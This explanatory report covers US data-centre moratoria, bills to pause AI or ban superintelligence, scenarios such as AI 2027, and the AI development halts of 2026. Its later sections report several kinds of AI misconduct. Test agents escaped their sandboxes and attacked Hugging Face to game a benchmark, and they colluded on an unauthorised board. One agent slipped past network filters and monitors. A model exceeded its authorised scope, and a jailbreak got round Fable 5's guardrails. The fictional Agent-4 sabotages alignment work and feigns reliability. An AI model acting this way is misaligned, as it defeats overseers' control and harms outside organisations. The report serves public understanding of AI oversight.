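Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, which expected the share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The effect on household bills depends on whether the local grid has power to spare. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 mostly eastern states, pays power stations in advance to be available. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of these payments for the year from June 2025, which customers cover through their bills. But Berkeley researchers found that between 2019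 and 2024 growing demand tended to hold prices down, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the wires.

Virginia has more data centres than any other state. In 2024, the state legislature's auditors concluded that the industry was paying its share, but that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. The evidence that data centres raise bills is therefore good where grids are crowded but poor for the country as a whole. The strain on grid capacity is easier to show, although developers' requests for power greatly overstate it, as they did in Texas.

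Data centres' water use is a local problem. Those in the United States directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public water systems supply. Virginia's auditors found that most sites used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Even an ordinary site can matter where water is already short. Corpus Christi, Texas, for example, has had severe droughts, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Cooling systems that recirculate water use much less of it but usually need more electricity.

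The auditors also found that about a third of Virginia's data centres were near homes, where some residents complained of a constant hum. That justifies rules on distance and noise better than a county-wide halt. The Louisiana data centre site that Meta announced in 2024 covers about 9 square kilometres, but the findings in Senator Sanders's moratorium bill describe the data centre as the size of Manhattan, which covers 59.

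Critics make two arguments about jobs. The first, that data centres employ few people, is well supported. In Virginia, a typical site needed about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 afterwards. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. The second argument is that the AI run in data centres will replace workers elsewhere. Sanders supports this mainly with predictions by executives, such as Amodei's prediction that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years. These forecasts come from people who sell AI, and blocking a data centre would affect such losses only indirectly.

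### The bill in Congress

Sanders announced the national bill on 25 March 2026 with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. He wanted more than cheaper electricity. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* called the measure "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Under the text before the U.S. Congress, construction could resume only once new laws ensured that:

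- federal officials approve AI products before release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and public policy prevents job losses;
- new data centres do not raise anyone's power bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change;
- the affected communities can reject a site;
- sites get no subsidies and create union jobs.

Hardly any large building could meet the environmental condition if officials read it literally. The bill is also stricter than most local moratoria because it would stop work already under way. It covers upgrades too, so it would probably prevent owners from replacing old chips with faster ones.

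The bill would forbid exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, to keep companies from building abroad instead. No country has such laws, so nearly all of these exports would stop at once. The energy secretary would publish quarterly figures for each site's water use, noise, emissions and jobs, and could inspect sites to check them. Those figures would help settle several of the disputes over local harm, and Congress could require them without a moratorium.

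Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely from the start to advance in either chamber, and Roll Call's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* (2026) reported that the Trump administration planned to back the industry. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

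### Local and state halts

Estimates of the number of local halts differ because some include failed attempts and none is complete. ForkLog reported that one tracker listed 58 moratoria in force on 14 April 2026. In August the National League of Cities counted 76 local governments that had tried to restrict data centres, most of them successfully, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. The League said its list was not exhaustive. The October figure of more than 300 comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on AI hardware.

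The movement crosses party lines. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused projects since February (Carolina Journal, *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*), and at least 26 measures have been passed or proposed in California since June (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*). As of the day after the November elections, Americans had voted on 47 local data centre measures during the year and chosen tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

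St. Charles, Missouri, was one of the first cities to act. It banned new data centres for a year in August 2025 (KBIA, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, 2026) and has since made the ban permanent. The city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, unanimously approved a 150-day pause in June 2026. The council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on 9 November to extend its moratorium until 30 June 2027. Until then, the city will not accept applications for rezoning or building permits to build, expand or operate a data centre.

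New York imposed the first statewide halt. On 4 June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order instead, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

### Texas pauses twice

Texas matters more to AI developers than any of these places because it has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had courted the industry, but on 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main grid, operated by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and told officials to approve no more until the audit was finished.

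Abbott (2026) gave two reasons in his letter. ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres, and some data centres had failed to answer an earlier state survey on water and power. Casper (2026) reported in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that the grid's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts. Abbott now wanted to know each project's owners, tax breaks, water sources, power supply and plans for limiting noise. He did not say which answers would be acceptable. The National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warned that officials could therefore treat similar projects differently.

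The pause left a large gap, because developers who powered a site with their own gas turbines didn't need a grid connection and could carry on. ERCOT said it could stop only grid connections of 75 megawatts or more, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing environmental permits, which affected the gas-powered sites.

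| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| What it stopped | New connections of 75 megawatts or more | Air and water permits for data centres and the power plants serving them |
| Who escaped it | Smaller sites, sites with their own power, areas outside ERCOT's grid | Sites that already had their permits |
| Ended | No public sign of an end by 28 November | 16 November 2026 |

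Public Citizen, a campaign group, found that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) was still clearing some construction permits during the permit pause, though the commission said it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The commission then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants send paper forms, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

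Abbott lost to Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permits resumed the following Monday. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that one of the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but had not published its findings, which are due on 10 December.

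The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that a building permit does not include a grid connection, so most queued projects are still waiting. The queue was mostly speculative. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first planning study. The top tier alone would still add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record, so Abbott's concern about the grid was reasonable.

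Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised to pause all new approvals until the legislature protects Texans. If she keeps that promise, sites with their own power would probably lose their exemption again. She also wants developers to hire union labour and give up non-disclosure agreements.

### What companies offered their neighbours

Companies have mainly offered to pay more of the cost. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to stop asking towns for property tax cuts. President Trump said that technology companies had agreed to bear more of the cost to utilities, and later suggested that they pay communities a "dividend". Texas already had a 2025 law that makes large users pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. In June 2026 Governor Abbott told regulators to make data centres pay the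 full cost (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026), but he still paused connections less than two months later.

Direct benefits have worked for single projects. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million for digital access, transport and environmental work in return for supporting a data centre. Oracle says Abilene expects about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus, even after a tax cut. The city's sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than a year earlier. Rents there have also risen by nearly 50%, so property owners may see the bargain differently from renters.

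Legal pressure has worked better against moratoria than offers of money, which ended none of those described here. Developers have sued over local halts, and several governments have rescinded or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq. Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county had no power to impose one. During most of Texas's permit pause, companies could do little except answer ERCOT's questions and wait.

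Some companies avoid the grid. Kern reports that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power and a customer, including a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without a grid connection. On-site power addresses the complaint about grid capacity but brings gas turbines and their pollution closer to the neighbours. Other companies can build in states that want them. According to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026), the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said after Hinojosa's victory that its members would keep building, and Trump said he would work with states that wanted the projects.

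### How much a building halt slows training

Claims about the effect of these halts differ widely. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch, cited in Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). SemiAnalysis checked the moratoria project by project in October and expected them to delay only three projects, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in moratorium areas.

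The two findings are compatible. Data Center Watch counts any local opposition that delays a project, even briefly, while SemiAnalysis asked which moratoria would delay a site. Many would not, because they do not cover the site, start after the developer has its permit, or expire before it needs one. Some governments also pause building before anyone has proposed a project, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes. But SemiAnalysis left out the Texas permit pause, and its customers include investors in the industry.

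SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. At that pace, builders add 2.3 gigawatts in about three weeks, which is a rough measure of the delay. Goldman Sachs estimated after the elections that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, including the quarter that is in Texas. The table applies these shares to the 2027 total and assumes that developers don't move any projects elsewhere.

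| What stops for a year | Share of new capacity | Construction time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoria to delay | 6% | 3 weeks |
| Everything planned in Texas | 25% | 3 months |
| Everything planned in states likely to restrict | 45% | 5 months |

If half of the affected projects found another site in time, the losses would halve. But a developer that moves needs new land, permits and power. Under draft Texas rules, it would also recover only 20% of what remained of its deposit after paying the utility's costs, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Training is easier to move than most computing, because no customer is waiting for an instant reply and the chips can be installed wherever power is available.

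The effect on frontier training should be smaller still, since the largest developers can choose which work to cut. A company short of chips could keep its training run going by delaying a new product or limiting customers' use. That would cost it revenue, so a long shortage would eventually affect training too.

The size limits in these rules also have little to do with the size of a training run. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 32,000 chips that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 45 megawatts, well below the 75-megawatt threshold for the Texas grid pause. The six finished buildings at Abilene have 618 megawatts, enough for about 440,000 such chips. A training run that could use all of them would pass 10²⁶ operations in about a week, and a moratorium on new construction would not prevent it because the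 buildings are already finished.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would slow training much more than the local halts, because developers could not move elsewhere in the United States or ship American chips to most other countries. They could still train on the chips already installed, and better methods would let them do more with those chips each year.

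## How halts come about: written scenarios and the halts of June to September 2026

Town councils halted data centres over electricity bills and noise. Stopping work on AI models would probably take a different kind of event. Since 2025 several writers have imagined what might cause such a halt, who would decide on it and how it would end. Between June and September 2026 the US government and two developers stopped some of this work, so we can compare the scenarios with what happened.

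### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its models to speed up AI research. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the race continues, because it seemed the most plausible to them, and then another in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

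In September 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of progress in methods every week. Researchers notice that adding random noise to the model improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging them. Probes of its internal workings also raise alarms, though these probes are known to give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Managers hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

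A whistleblower then gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives, which votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain disconnects the copies of Agent-4 from their shared memory, and researchers question them separately about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts the model down.

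OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold that Agent-4 could reach, so even during the slowdown a month brings as much progress in methods as 20 months of human work without AI. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain.

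By December DeepCent has caught up. China wants both countries to slow down, but neither government believes inspections could prove the other's honesty, and they reach no agreement. In January OpenBrain produces a model that its researchers consider safe. The president decides in February to race, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028.

The committee never sets a condition for ending the slowdown. The slowdown gradually ends because researchers solve the immediate problem in about three months, with AI doing most of the work, and because a rival is close. Three months is an optimistic guess, and *AI 2027* does not recommend this course to anyone. OpenBrain also has a comfortable lead over its American rivals in the story. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by the same group, two American rivals trail OpenBrain by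 only one month, which the group considered closer to the real situation at the start of 2026. A company with so small a lead could hardly stop alone for three months and stay ahead.

In July 2026 the group published a plan that it does recommend. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their introduction to a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say the United States and China would make a deal, with verification, to ban runaway self-improvement. Life would still change very quickly, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

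### Four paths and an off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Both work at MIRI, and Scher later helped draft the institute's treaty. Only the first response is built around a halt, but any of the four could lead to one.

| Path | Who decides | What could start a halt | What could end it | Risk of losing control, in their view |
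|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments acting together | Enough political will, perhaps after an emergency | Justified confidence that work can resume safely | Low |
| US National Project | The US government | Leaders conclude that their own project is too dangerous | Not specified | High |
| Light-Touch | Mostly companies | Government steps in | Not specified | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states | A rival seems close to a decisive lead | States can no longer watch or sabotage one another's projects | Medium |

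Barnett and Scher use "off switch" to mean the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They want governments to build these now, whether or not governments ever use them. If governments decided to halt, there would be up to three stages: a response to the immediate emergency, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium that might last decades.

The United States could make the first pause alone if it had a large enough lead. This would allow time for negotiations, and the sacrifice involved would show other governments that Washington took the danger seriously. If the American lead were small, China would have to pause at the same time.

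Barnett and Scher's risk ratings are their own judgements, and they rest on the belief that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. Someone who doubts that might rate a national project as less risky. The case for building the off switch is easier to accept, since it requires only the belief that governments might one day want to stop. But its builders would have to decide who may use it, and Barnett and Scher note that false alarms could do harm. One of the roughly 400 research questions they list is whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what legal powers.

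### A one-month pause promised in advance

Another proposal would set the trigger for a halt in advance. The United States would promise to stop frontier development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI begins to speed up technological progress enormously. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had started, using benchmarks, investment and economic statistics as guides. The pause should come early enough that AI could not yet seize control and no country was far ahead, but late enough that politicians could see what was happening and use AI to help them deliberate.

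During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and other issues the explosion might raise, such as new weapons, resources in space, and rights for AI systems that might be able to suffer. Any other country that verifiably paused could send delegates. The convention could extend the pause if it needed more time.

A threshold agreed in advance gives politicians and campaigners something to prepare for, whereas gradual progress never forces a decision. A one-month halt also looks like a small setback, because effective compute rises by about 25% in a month at the growth rates used above to estimate overhang, and the American lead over China is several months. The setback would be larger once AI does the research. At the pace of Agent-4, one month would bring more than four years of ordinary progress in methods.

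One objection is that a country about to win has little reason to stop. Supporters answer that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal the models, cut off supplies or attack first. That benefit is real if the rivals understand what is coming, but a month's pause would also give them more time to steal the models. The convention would meet too late if the explosion took days, and it would be unnecessary if the explosion took decades, because ordinary politics could cope.

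The panel may be the weakest part. Anthropic's own scientists had trouble saying whether a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, even though they could test the model as they liked. Companies and officials would put heavy pressure on a panel deciding for the whole country to wait for clearer evidence.

### Warning shots and the reasons to doubt them

Many people who want a halt expect a warning shot to bring it about: an incident that is alarming or harmful but not catastrophic, after which governments or companies do what they refused to do before. Barnett and Scher give as examples a small disaster, an AI that slowly gathers resources on its own, and one that tries to do something its developers never intended and fails. For such an incident to produce a lasting halt, several things have to go right:

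- It has to happen before any catastrophe, and people have to notice it.
- Decision-makers have to see it as evidence about AI in general, not just about one company's carelessness.
- They need some means of stopping the work.
- They have to deal with the underlying problem, not only with the fault that caused the incident.

Barnett and Scher raise doubts about all four. The first warning could come from a system that nobody can stop. There may be no emergency plan, and people may settle for superficial, local fixes. They also observe that evidence that convinces some people often fails to convince others.

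Suppose an official puts the chance that AI will escape human control at 5%, and thinks a certain incident is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If the incident happens, she should raise her estimate to about 14%. A colleague who started at 30% should rise to about 56%. But someone who blames a badly configured test, and would expect such accidents whether or not the danger is real, has no reason to change his estimate.

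In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-4 does nothing dramatic because it can gain more by appearing reliable, and the only warning is a leaked memo full of circumstantial evidence. Visible accidents may come mainly from systems too clumsy to pose the greatest danger. Barnett and Scher suggest that researchers could stage safe demonstrations instead of waiting for accidents, though a sceptic can always say that the researchers set up the result.

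### June 2026: the government takes Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government imposed the first of the 2026 halts. In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra guardrails. If a user asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model would answer instead, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

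On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

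The Commerce Department gave the order in a private letter. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, was an "is informed" letter under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Such a letter tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. It takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule would normally require, according to Lawfare. Just Security notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

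The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a foreigner who asks Claude a question receives only an answer, not the model itself, and Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Lawfare found the legal argument at least plausible on its face.

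The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's guardrails and use it like Mythos. A "trusted partner" had reported it. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells competing models. Amazon's researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). S&P Global reported that Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk.

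Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models could do the same. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use these models to find and fix flaws in their own software, so taking them offline hurts defenders too. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell who was right. The dispute was hard to separate from politics, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March and the company was suing over it.

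On 26 June the department let Anthropic reopen Mythos to some approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The halt had lasted 18 days, and customers began regaining access on 1 July. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Gold describes the risks that Anthropic and the government addressed as undisclosed. Other developers therefore learned little about how to avoid or end such an order.

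This partly answers Barnett and Scher's question about the president's powers. The government can take a model off the market within hours, using a law written for exports. But the letter did not cover training, and it applied only to foreigners. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut off all its customers, and a developer that could reliably check nationality could have kept serving Americans.

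### July and August 2026: the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

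Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. OpenAI had not noticed that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company, which was perhaps the most worrying part of the incident.

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, according to Choussat and Khoja's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Experts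 told Fortune that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories wanted the government to hold them all to the same rules.

OpenAI stopped some work on its own. On 18 August it said that it had paused for two weeks the part of its latest models' reinforcement learning meant to prepare them for release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold and restarted it on 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

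On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first of them in April, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

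### September 2026: a second escape and a wider pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past the company's network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped this run and then all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of those models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI's own dates fit the September incident better, though the earlier ones may have made the company act more firmly.

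OpenAI promised to resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restricted internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than that no route exists.

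OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

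OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Neither ANI nor *The Straits Times* gave a new release date when they reported that training had resumed.

### The halts and the scenarios compared

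| Date in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–30 June | A reported way round Fable 5's guardrails | All customer access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Other Claude models; the order did not cover training | 18 days | Commerce Department, though Anthropic extended it to Americans |
| Announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release | Other kinds of training | 2 weeks | OpenAI |
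| Until 28 August | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller runs, after the two-week pause | Weeks; start date unclear | OpenAI |
| Announced 31 August | Probably the break-ins during Anthropic's tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| 20 September–1 October | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days | OpenAI |
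| Reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Its public release in October | Training of frontier models, from 1 October | No end date announced | OpenAI |

The July and September halts followed the pattern that the warning-shot hypothesis predicts: agents did something their developers had not intended, the damage was limited, and a company stopped work. The June order came about because officials feared that people would misuse the model. No panel of experts declared a threshold crossed. OpenAI itself decided on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework, but began a restricted release two days later.

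In *AI 2027*, a joint committee of officials and executives decides whether to slow down. In 2026 the two groups acted separately. The government restricted who could use two finished models, and only the companies stopped any training. Boards or outside evaluators may have influenced those decisions, but none is known to have had the power to force a pause or prevent a restart.

Competitors did not stop when OpenAI did. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters) and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google). Anthropic's pause in August seems to have been a response to its own incidents. The closest thing to a shared halt came in June, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. OpenAI complied but said this should not become normal procedure. A government can restrain two rivals at once, as Barnett and Scher would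 expect, though here it only limited who could use the models.

OpenAI probably lost little ground by stopping alone. At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, effective compute rises by about 8% in 11 days, and the leading American laboratories are usually weeks or months apart. The pauses therefore show that a developer will accept a short delay after an embarrassing incident, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept one that lost it the lead, as OpenBrain's did.

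The second escape is the best evidence for Barnett and Scher's fear of local patches. OpenAI had paused, strengthened its controls and restarted, and within a month another agent was on the internet. During the September pause, OpenAI again worked mainly on containment, through software fixes, tighter networks and better monitoring. Containment is useful whatever the agents' aims are, and the tests found flaws that could have led to worse incidents. But it doesn't explain why the agents keep trying to get out, the question the safety team in *AI 2027* stopped to answer.

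None of the halts known to have ended outlasted its immediate cause. The government lifted its order once Anthropic had satisfied officials about the guardrails, and OpenAI resumed training once it had fixed the weaknesses it had found. GPT-6.1 Astra was still shelved when training restarted, but nobody had reported that the model's fault was fixed. Anthropic's training delay in November was different, because no particular incident had prompted it.

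## September to December 2026: bills to ban superintelligence and proposals to slow it

The halts in summer 2026 were short and unplanned. That autumn, legislators in Washington and London proposed halts that would last for years or permanently, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to slow down instead.

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it with Casar on 23 September. The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill dates from the same month. ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 compute-cap treaty, has published the bill's text. The table draws on the American sponsors' release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and on ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

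| | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence means | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services |
| Forbidden for good | Developing or deploying it | Developing, deploying or operating it, and automating AI research |
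| Halted for a time | Advanced AI development, until a new department has set rules | Nothing automatically, but the Home Secretary can order halts |
| Who enforces it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary |
| Heaviest penalties | 20 years in prison; dissolution of a company | Life in prison; a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Duties abroad | Seek international agreements, work with allies, use export controls | Seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings twice a year |

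### The American bill: a pause with no deadline

After the American pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors' summary sets no deadline for the rules that would end the pause. Writing them might take years, as it did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and its main rule on mortgage lending took effect in January 2014. The president could end the pause early by appointing officials to write lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished.

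The department would also monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and supervise the removal of those abilities. Supervising removal may be its hardest job, because researchers cannot reliably prove that a model has permanently lost an ability. A company that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action forcing it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

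Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before it was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won control of Congress in November. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then, and Trump could veto any successor until January 2029.

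### Would it ban models already on sale?

The answer depends on wording that changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

If "human" means a typical adult, Claude and ChatGPT already meet that definition. They can translate, write code, summarise contracts and solve mathematics problems better than most adults, and that range of tasks is not narrow. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the newly released GPT-6 Astra might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. On this reading of "human", the ban would outlaw products that hundreds of millions of people use, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of those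 products.

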